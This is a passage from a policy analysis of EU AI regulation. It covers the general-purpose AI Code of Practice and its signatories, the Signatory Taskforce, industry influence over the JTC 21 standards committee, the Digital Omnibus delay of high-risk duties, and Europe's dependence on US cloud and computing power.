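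That example comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed how firm and detailed the commitments were. It scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 51 percent.

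The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately high standard, and the scores do not cover Anthropic's later policy of February 2026. The researchers also did not test compliance with the Code, although they note that some of their criteria resemble its measures. Still, the gap between 18 and 51 percent shows that there was no single "industry practice" for the Code's drafters to copy, so they had to choose between companies.

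On several points, the Code is stricter than most companies' own policies were. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive for risk. Under the Code, companies should assign responsibility for risk oversight at board level, and responsibility for monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development. An internal audit function is part of the standard way to comply. Companies also scored between 0 and 10 percent on plans for finding new kinds of risk, which the Code addresses by requiring open-ended testing. According to METR, only Google DeepMind and Nvidia covered manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must now assess.

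The comparison also shows that the Code requires less on discrimination than some companies had already offered. Nvidia's policy covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and Cohere's covers illegal discriminatory outcomes, but the Code leaves discrimination off its list of compulsory risks. Two companies' policies do not prove that assessing discrimination risks works well, but they weaken any argument that requiring such an assessment would have been impractical.

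The drafters seem to have selected the industry's better practices and added some that few companies had. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that this would shift leading developers towards safer practices, which is plausible for those with weaker policies. But the Code also lets each company set its own limits, which is the central feature of the companies' own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The Code improves on this by requiring measurable tiers, though each company still decides where to set them.

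#### Who decides what counts as best practice

The companies' influence could also grow after publication, because several duties depend on terms whose meaning will change. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. The regulated companies' agreement therefore sets the standard, which is close to the outcome Oleart and Flores Moleón warned about. If the companies all stopped using an expensive test, it might no longer be best practice.

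The Code requires its most important methods, including model evaluation and risk modelling, to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It does not specify who determines where that forefront is. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies' own practice is not enough to determine this, and that academics, civil society and independent experts must take part. It proposes that a method should qualify if companies can feasibly use it, its benefits justify its burden, and outsiders can verify the claims made for it.

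This reading of the definition is convincing, since a standard that must go beyond what providers accept cannot depend only on their acceptance, but it is still a proposal. The Future Society, which co-wrote the memo, recommends that the AI Office keep a register of state-of-the-art methods and set up secure channels for anyone to submit evidence. Without such measures, an academic who develops a better test has no obvious way to make companies use it.

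The Commission has begun to clarify other parts of the Code. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of how companies should divide responsibility for risk. The analysis draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist. If officials use guidance like this, companies will have less room to decide what a vague commitment means.

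### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and European developers such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Five of the eight companies that Oleart and Flores Moleón mainly mean by "Big Tech" had signed in full. Apple and Nvidia were not on the list. xAI, the developer of Grok, had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

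Reports in August 2025 put the number of signatories at about 26. The Commission's page does not explain why its current list is shorter. Companies may have withdrawn, as the Code allows, or the two counts may have treated partial or unconfirmed signatures differently. Most of the best-known Western developers are on the current list, so the lower number is a poor guide to how much of the market the Code covers.

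Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta's refusal is weak evidence about its safety practices. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's policy at 21 percent, slightly above Google DeepMind's and well above Cohere's, although Google and Cohere both signed. Mistral also signed, but by the time of that study it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

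The signatures therefore show which companies accept the Code as their route to compliance, not how safe their models are. The missing signatures also create a problem for the AI Office that has little to do with capture. Major developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are among the companies that did not sign. A company cannot withdraw such a model once copies have spread, so officials particularly need to know about its risks before release. The Act gives them ways to find out, but the Code's timetable for reports does not bind companies that did not sign.

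### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that sign the Code can also join the Signatory Taskforce, which discusses how to apply it. The AI Office announced the group in early 2026 and published its rules of procedure, called the Vademecum, together with a list of members. Joining is optional, but most signatories have done so, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (Werner, 2026). The Commission modelled the group on a similar one for its code on disinformation.

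The AI Office chairs the Taskforce and convenes it at least once a year, though members can ask for more meetings. Members discuss how to carry out the Code's commitments, as well as new technology and research, and may comment on guidance documents. The AI Office uses the meetings to explain its expectations, and the group can consult outsiders. The Taskforce's rules require the AI Office to register meetings and publish a general summary of each, leaving out commercial secrets.

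The group met four times in 2026, on 30 January, 13 March, 27 March and 17 July, although its rules required only one meeting that year. At the July meeting, the AI Office explained how data on the real use of a model could supplement the tests a company runs before release. It also reviewed what companies must tell rightholders about their web crawlers, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, by the civil society project CADE.

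One item covered "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company's framework reserves the right to change its approach to safety if a competitor releases a more capable but possibly unsafe model. Corvane, for instance, might release its model with weaker safeguards because a rival's model already offers the same help to hackers. Holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, as Stelling and colleagues had warned. The AI Office told members to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

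Of all the arrangements around the Code, the Taskforce comes closest to what Oleart and Flores Moleón call co-stewardship. Its members are the companies that the Code binds, and they help work out what it requires of them. Their comments on guidance may matter more than a vote on the Code's wording would, because a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" means little until officials explain it. The Taskforce does not include civil society groups, rightholders or companies that build on the models, unless they have signed as providers. It also leaves out the large developers that refused to sign, so it does not represent the whole industry.

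The term fits less well in other respects. The Taskforce can comment on guidance but cannot adopt it, and the AI Office must still hold its normal public consultations, where anyone can object. The Taskforce also has no role in deciding whether a member has broken the rules. At least by the public account, the AI Office used the July meeting to limit the companies' discretion, which is ordinary supervision. Regulators in many fields meet the companies they oversee, and a company that learns early what officials expect is more likely to comply.

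The summaries are too general to show whether the companies also influence the AI Office. They set out the Office's position on marginal-risk clauses, but not which companies wanted the clauses or what those companies argued. If the Office published the Taskforce's comments on draft guidance with its own replies, outsiders could trace changes as they did with the drafts of the Code. For now, "co-steward" describes the companies' privileged place in discussions about the rules better than any power they may have over enforcement.

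## Technical standards and the Digital Omnibus, 2021 to 2026

The Code applies only to general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU relies on harmonised standards for the details. For example, the Act requires makers of these systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level and to use representative data, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable or when data are representative enough. Lawmakers left those questions to private standards bodies, whose slow progress later gave the Commission a reason to postpone the duties.

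The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, with laws setting essential requirements and standards supplying the technical details. Most of these standards dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights as well. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna (2023) warned that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret such rights. *Standardised bias?* describes a related dilemma, in which standards bodies have little authority to settle these questions alone, but people with opposing interests may never agree on an answer.

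### From request to vote

In May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act, the Commission started the process by formally asking CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It did not ask ETSI, the third European standards body. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation based on interviews, public documents and LinkedIn profiles, reports that the Commission left ETSI out because it thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act.

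CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts in its five working groups draft the standards. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, appoint these experts, but the experts speak for themselves and their employers in the working groups. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone from a member country can comment without joining a national body (ETUC newsletter, 2025).

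The national bodies then vote. Each one settles its position beforehand in a "mirror committee" of its own members, which can include companies, universities and campaign groups. If the draft passes, the Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. The standard has its special legal effect only once it is cited. Parliament and the member states can still object, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

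A company can therefore influence a standard mainly by helping to write the draft in a working group and by helping to decide how one or more countries vote on it.

### What it costs to take part

National bodies charge membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. Staff time is a bigger obstacle. Natalia Giorgi, who follows JTC 21 for the European Trade Union Confederation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and collecting feedback was a full-time job. A person at another non-profit needed nine months just to get access to documents. One insider estimated that on a national committee with dozens of members, about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. A company that can pay one of those five has far more influence than most other members.

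Large companies can also join the national body of every country where they have a branch. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to disclose whose interests they represent. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy on bias testing, for example, can offer it as the starting text. If the committee accepts it, the company will find the standard easy to follow.

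EU law partly compensates for this by giving four organisations the right to take part, but not to vote. They represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, and they receive EU grants. The European Commission described the arrangement in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, and listed average annual grants that add up to about 4.2 million euros. The trade union confederation gets 366,000 euros of that. The grants cover the organisations' work on all standards, not only those for AI.

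The four organisations have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules). The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. Their lack of a vote matters less during drafting, when they can still persuade others, than when national bodies decide whether to adopt the draft.

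### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The group therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 or whom others described as members. It added a few more from conference pages and similar sources, for a total of 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 (16 percent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 percent) from civil society.

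This was a sample, since the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership, and people who advertise their committee work online may differ from those who don't. Consultants, for example, have a commercial reason to mention it. The group saw no reason to expect such a bias but reported no test for it.

The figures are better evidence of industry's influence than of Big Tech's. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for US ones. The investigation identified four current Microsoft employees, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, or about 5 percent of the 143. Four more worked for IBM. The argument that Big Tech dominates JTC 21 therefore depends on what these companies' representatives do on the committee. Interviewees said that Microsoft staff regularly led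 at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but usually has the time and standing to influence it.

The few published national lists show even less civil society involvement.

| Committee | Companies | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
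| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 members |

JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed out that national bodies take turns as hosts and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. It acknowledged that industry was in the majority, but considered this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that civil society had more experts on the committee than was usual for product safety rules.

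According to the Commission, a survey by JTC 21 in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on the standards bodies' internal platform, and the Commission's summary gives neither the number of replies nor the share of each group. Neither the survey nor Corporate Europe Observatory's count measures who writes the text of the standards, and the two differ less than they seem to. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 45 percent of the people worked for neither companies nor consultancies. A few self-employed consultants who called themselves independent in the survey could account for much of the difference.

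### Secrecy and the Ombudsman

A published list of members and their employers would settle most of this dispute. But under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants are not to identify other participants or their employers, and the bodies' rules keep working documents internal. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

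Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including publication of minutes and members' affiliations. The Commission refused, arguing that expert group members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but it is not a reason to leave affiliations unpublished, because members can disclose which company they work for and still take part.

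The two sides also disagreed about the law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing finalised harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not ruled on drafts or minutes.

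Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. Anjinho also suggested how the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open. The decision does not settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21, a question outside the Ombudsman's powers because the standards bodies are private organisations.

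### The attempt to use an international standard

CEN and CENELEC often adopt standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which are global bodies. Companies that sell worldwide prefer this because they can follow one standard everywhere. More than a third of JTC 21's projects in autumn 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Civil society groups with a right to attend JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend the global committees, where companies are even more prominent.

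The main conflict was over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to an expert who sat on both the global and the European committees, large US companies pushed hard to make it the European standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text also edited the corresponding project in JTC 21.

ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard, the maker of a recruitment tool could weigh unfair treatment of applicants against the sales it would lose by fixing the problem. The Act would not allow that trade-off. The Commission concluded that the standard was unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where necessary.

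The companies therefore failed to get the international standard adopted unchanged, and the Commission's review worked as the Ombudsman later described. But the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people interviewed for *Bias baked in* suspected that large companies wanted such delays because they preferred to deal with the subject at the global level, though nobody produced a document to support this.

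### How the standards fell behind

An ETUC (2025) newsletter from June 2025 listed 11 documents on AI published by CEN and CENELEC, covering subjects such as terminology, data quality, environmental sustainability and the treatment of bias. Most came from ISO and IEC. These documents can help engineers, but following them does not give a company the presumption of compliance. The Commission wrote in February 2026 that it had not yet cited any standard produced under its AI Act request.

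The timetable had been too optimistic. The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but made its first request before lawmakers had finished the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. These problems have little to do with lobbying. Turning a right to equal treatment into a test for software would probably have been a struggle even if no companies had taken part.

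At a plenary in Copenhagen in late 2025, JTC 21 received a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. Faster work could worsen the imbalance, since a company with several experts can answer a long draft in two weeks more easily than a charity with one.

Once the standards are published, AI providers also need time to apply them. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) concluded that this takes at least 12 months, longer than the original schedule allowed. It also warned that the annual cost of compliance could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian and Jäck had some stake in the subject, since Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and Jäck works for the policy institute of an investment firm. But the paper also criticised the imbalance of influence in standards committees, so campaign groups are not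 the only ones making that complaint.

In theory, a company could comply without a standard by working out its own method from the text of the Act. A large company can pay lawyers to do this and defend the result. For a small one, having no standard may be more of a burden than following one, which is why the missing standards were a persuasive argument for delay.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

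In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several EU digital laws, without waiting for its planned review of the EU's digital rules. One part of the package would change the AI Act, and the other dealt mainly with data law.

Under the AI proposal, the Commission could have started the high-risk duties once standards or other support were ready. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates on which the duties could start to apply. The law firm presents this timing as a matter of feasibility that leaves the duties themselves unchanged.

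*AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that Members of Parliament had doubts about a plan that gave the Commission more control over the timetable and concentrated supervision in the AI Office. The adopted law simply moved the deadlines to the two dates. This is more predictable for companies, and another delay in JTC 21 will not automatically postpone the duties again. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, though, companies will have the same argument for a further extension.

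Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the package, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). That was less than two weeks before most high-risk duties would have applied.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Adopted |
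| High-risk duties for AI safety components in regulated products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Adopted |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Adopted, effective December 2026 |
| More time to meet some transparency rules, for systems already on the market | Adopted |
| Lighter compliance for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" | Adopted |
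| More power for the AI Office | Adopted |
| Wider Digital Omnibus, including data law | Proposed in November 2025; in June 2026, lawyers expected talks to last well into 2027 |
| New regulation on European standardisation | Proposed by October 2026 |

The most important benefit for companies is extra time, up to 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for those built into products. If a biased recruitment tool rejects an applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still rely on data protection and equality law, but the tool's maker will not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality or human oversight.

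The Commission also proposed changes unrelated to timing. The Act requires a provider to register its system in a public database if the provider decides that the system does only preparatory work and so is not high-risk. The Commission proposed to end that requirement. According to Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection authorities advised against this, saying it would undermine accountability and public trust. Without registration, regulators would find it harder to discover that a company had wrongly exempted itself from the high-risk rules.

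Lawmakers have not yet agreed on the data-law part, which would amend eight laws, so it is too early to count it as a victory for companies. Mondaq reported in June 2026 that Parliament and the member states would probably not settle their negotiating positions until after the summer break. The outcome could matter more to Oleart and Flores Moleón's criticism of data extraction than the new AI deadlines do.

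### Who wanted more time

The Commission's main argument was competitiveness. Its single market strategy lists slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to trade within the EU, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). On this view, European companies lose money when they must comply with a law and nobody can tell them how. The argument is strongest for smaller firms, which are least able to interpret the Act alone.

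Technology companies had the means to press for changes. Oleart and Flores Moleón name Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google among the sector's top spenders on lobbying in Brussels. Comparing what these companies requested with what lawmakers adopted gives better evidence of the companies' influence than their budgets do.

The 46 European chief executives who had called in July 2025 for a two-year pause got part of what they wanted. In November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, and lawmakers settled on a delay of 16 months or less. They did not pause the duties for general-purpose models.

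This result does not fully match the warning about Big Tech. The duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on companies such as Google and OpenAI, went ahead. The high-risk rules apply to a much larger group, including makers of medical devices and recruitment software, many of them European. Large US companies that sell high-risk systems also benefited, but they may not have been the main beneficiaries.

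The delay meets two of the three requirements in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The Act's original dates provide a baseline, and the postponement is a clear shift in industry's favour. The third requirement, showing what caused the shift, is harder to meet because the standards really were late. The case would be strong if there were proof that companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 and then used the lack of standards to demand a delay, but so far there are only a few insiders' suspicions, mostly about quality management.

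### Acceleration or reversal

In a separate 2026 paper on the Omnibus, Flores Moleón and Oleart see it as an acceleration of existing EU policy rather than a break with it. Others believe that the EU reversed a stricter policy under pressure from industry and the United States. Restoring the original Act would solve much of the problem if the Omnibus was a reversal, but Flores Moleón and Oleart's reading implies that the Act was already part of the problem.

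Good evidence suggests that the policy had not changed much. The three-country paper of 2023 had already put competitiveness ahead of binding duties, and the Act promotes innovation alongside safety and rights. Oleart and Flores Moleón point out in their August study that the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of 2025 referred to an "AI race" in which Europe risked falling behind. Lawmakers had also chosen to rely on industry-heavy standards bodies before anyone proposed the Omnibus, which made the delay easier to justify.

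However, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties just before they were due to apply. For the people these systems assess, a right that starts 16 months late is a loss, even if the wording of the law has barely changed. The attempt to drop registration was also a retreat from what Parliament and the member states had agreed only two years earlier.

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus is better described as a postponement than a reversal. The high-risk duties remain in the law, the AI Office gained powers, and lawmakers added a ban. A critique on Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the new ban "a good rule" that closes a real gap, but argues that otherwise Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". A second postponement in 2027, or a data-law agreement that substantially weakened existing protections, would strengthen the case for calling it a reversal.

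Even if Flores Moleón and Oleart are right about continuity, that does not show that companies caused the policy, since officials may have wanted from the start for European industry to grow.

### Who should write the standards?

The simplest remedy would be to pay for more civil society experts. The EU already funds some, and has offered grants for academics and small companies to work on AI standards. More money would help groups that now have one person following several drafts, but they would still have no final vote. Companies would also still dominate most national mirror committees unless governments paid for seats there too.

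The Commission could also write the rules itself, since Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and might fill the gaps with guidance, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns of unresolved copyright questions and a risk of fragmentation if the EU extends the use of such specifications in product law before it reforms the standards system.

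Common specifications would make an elected or publicly accountable body responsible for the result, but they would still require technical knowledge. The Commission could review the drafts in February 2025 with a dozen officials. Writing common specifications would take more people, and if the Commission had to borrow them from industry, much of the original problem would return, less visibly.

At a March 2026 hearing held by the EESC, an EU committee, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum made the more radical proposal that the EU stop outsourcing such standards and give the work to an accountable body with balanced representation (EESC, 2026). ANEC would keep the present system but make the Commission responsible for ensuring that standards respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also wants a permanent team of reviewers from several disciplines, according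 to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. Such a team would help most when a standard is technically sound but lets the company decide a question about rights.

The employers' group BusinessEurope (2026) wants less change. It supports faster and more inclusive standard-setting, but wants to keep making decisions by consensus and stay aligned with international standards. Alignment has a drawback when the international standard was written for a different purpose, as the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows.

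By October 2026 the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that it includes transparency and inclusivity requirements and provisions on common specifications. Adach welcomed the plan on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal. The AI standards are due to be in use by December 2027, so JTC 21 will probably have to finish most of them under the existing rules.

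## Cloud, computing power and the cost of compliance

Oleart and Flores Moleón also claim that the EU's approach entrenches dependence on privately owned infrastructure, but they give no market data. If they are right, Europe should have become more dependent on US cloud services and computing power since the Act, and the Act should give companies some reason to rely more on both.

### The cloud market before and after the Act

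A hospital or start-up that uses the cloud rents computing power, storage and software tools over the internet instead of running its own machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 percent of the European market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has barely moved since. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each.

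Nearly all of this shift happened before the Act. Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share* reported that the three US companies already had 69 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2021, when the Act had only just been proposed. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold.

The European Commission set out the reasons in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), when it proposed a new law on cloud and AI in June 2026. US companies started earlier and had large government contracts at home, including one worth 600 million dollars from the CIA in 2013. They could spread the cost of data centres over customers worldwide and sell everything from storage to office software in one place. Leaving is expensive because customers face long contracts, proprietary data formats and fees for moving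 their data out. Providers also attract start-ups early with free credits, worth up to 100,000 dollars from Amazon and 150,000 from Microsoft. A company that has built its product with one provider's tools rarely wants to rebuild it with another's.

None of these causes is related to the AI Act, but the stable market share does not prove that the Act is harmless. Synergy published its figures on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, so they could not show how the market responded afterwards. A constant share of a fast-growing market also means that more European organisations depend on the same three companies each year.

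### Computing power for AI

Training and running large AI models takes specialised chips, and Europe has few of them. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) gives the capacity of known AI supercomputers by region, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI. The table shows capacity in quintillions (billions of billions) of operations per second, with shares calculated from the regional totals.

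| Date | EU capacity | US capacity | EU share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | 16 | 75 | 11% | 49% |
| August 2024, when the Act entered into force | 40 | 411 | 5% | 50% |
| July 2025 | 85 | 1,401 | 4% | 69% |

The EU's share of computing capacity fell by more than half before the Act entered into force. In the following year, European capacity doubled, but US capacity more than tripled. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so a few large projects can change these figures. In June 2025 alone, the EU total rose by 44 percent.

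Other estimates also show Europe far behind. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario, puts Europe's current share of computing power at roughly 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, estimates that at the start of 2026 Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, while the United States had about 1.4 million. If all confirmed and likely projects go ahead, Europe will have 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. That would reduce the US lead from about 11:1 to 6:1, though companies often delay or cancel data centres.

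Some causes of Europe's slow growth are easier to document than any effect of AI regulation. According to the Commission's assessment, industrial electricity costs about 19 cents per kilowatt-hour in the EU and 9 cents in the United States. In established hubs such as Frankfurt and Dublin, connecting a data centre to the grid takes seven to ten years.

Computing power located in Europe can still belong to US companies. If Microsoft builds a data centre near Frankfurt, it adds to the computing power on European soil without making Europe less dependent on Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This increase is the clearest sign among these figures that dependence has deepened since the Act. But the trend is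 worldwide, and the Act does not restrict who may build or own data centres, so the Act is unlikely to have caused it.

### What public bodies use

Figures for governments are much less complete. The best come from the Netherlands, where the national Court of Audit examined 1,588 cloud services used by central government. More than half came from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, according to the European Commission. The assessment also mentions Finland's State Treasury, which uses Oracle and Microsoft, and a recent partnership between the Flemish government and Microsoft. Without comparable figures from earlier years, these examples cannot show whether public bodies have become more dependent since the Act.

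Even less is known about their use of AI. A Commission study based on 31 interviews in eight public administrations found that civil servants often try out commercial AI tools outside official channels, which the Commission calls "shadow AI" (European Commission, 2026). A count of government contracts would not include this use.

Relying on foreign providers has already caused problems. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a service after being sanctioned by the United States. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities. In response to such risks, Finland postponed moving its election management system to Amazon's cloud, and France is replacing US video-conferencing software in its public services with an open-source alternative.

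These examples support the general concern about private infrastructure, but they are about services that governments buy. They do not show that the AI Office depends on a company's servers when it supervises that company.

### How compliance could favour large companies

The Act could still increase dependence indirectly by making it harder for small competitors to survive. Many compliance costs are fixed. Writing a risk assessment, for example, takes about as long for a product with ten customers as for one with ten thousand. The Commission accepts this argument in the impact assessment for its own cloud rules, where it says that complying with different national rules costs large US providers a smaller share of their revenue as they grow.

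A company with fewer customers has to recover more of a fixed compliance cost from each one. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, worth about 170,000 euros, would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros. Verification would add 3,000 to 7,500 euros, bringing the total to 14,500 euros at the upper end. Suppose a small company and a large one each spend that much on a recruitment tool. If the small company sells it to ten employers and the large one to a thousand, the small company has to recover 1,450 euros from each customer, compared with 14.50 euros for the large one.

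The estimate is old, predates the final text and leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which a large manufacturer may already have. It also covers only high-risk systems. There are no reliable figures for developers of general-purpose models of any size, so a similar calculation for them has to rest on assumptions. Mistral had 18 employees during the negotiations in 2023. Two people working full-time on compliance would have been 11 percent of its staff. The same share of a company with 5,000 employees would be about 550 people.

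#### Building on someone else's model

The Act may also encourage companies to use an existing model instead of training their own. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model must meet the rules for the tool, but the model's provider is responsible for the model's documentation, copyright policy and training summary. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit would be 10^25, far more than most start-ups could afford. A start-up that trains its own general-purpose model, by contrast, takes on the provider's duties from the beginning.

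This gives small companies a reason to rent models from large ones, though probably a weak one, because training a competitive model costs so much that paperwork will rarely determine whether a company does it. The rule also treats European and US models alike, so a start-up gets the same benefit from building on a Mistral model as on a Google one. The rule favours existing developers over newcomers, and it helps Big Tech mainly because most of the leading developers are American.

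#### Evidence from data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is the best-known test of whether digital rules favour large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They recorded which outside technology vendors each site used, for example to measure traffic or show advertisements.

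Shortly after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which made the market 17 percent more concentrated. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained most in relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising vendors, the group regulators had examined most closely.

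The likely mechanism could apply to AI. A website owner who is unsure what the law requires may feel safer with Google than with an unknown supplier, and an employer choosing a recruitment tool could reason the same way. But a website owner can drop a vendor by deleting a few lines of code, and restore it just as easily once concern about the law fades. Replacing an AI model takes more work, so companies might react more slowly to the AI Act, and any shift towards large suppliers could last longer. The GDPR also applies broadly similar duties to companies of all sizes, whereas the AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for the most capable models. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for concentration once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, but the study does not predict how much they will find.

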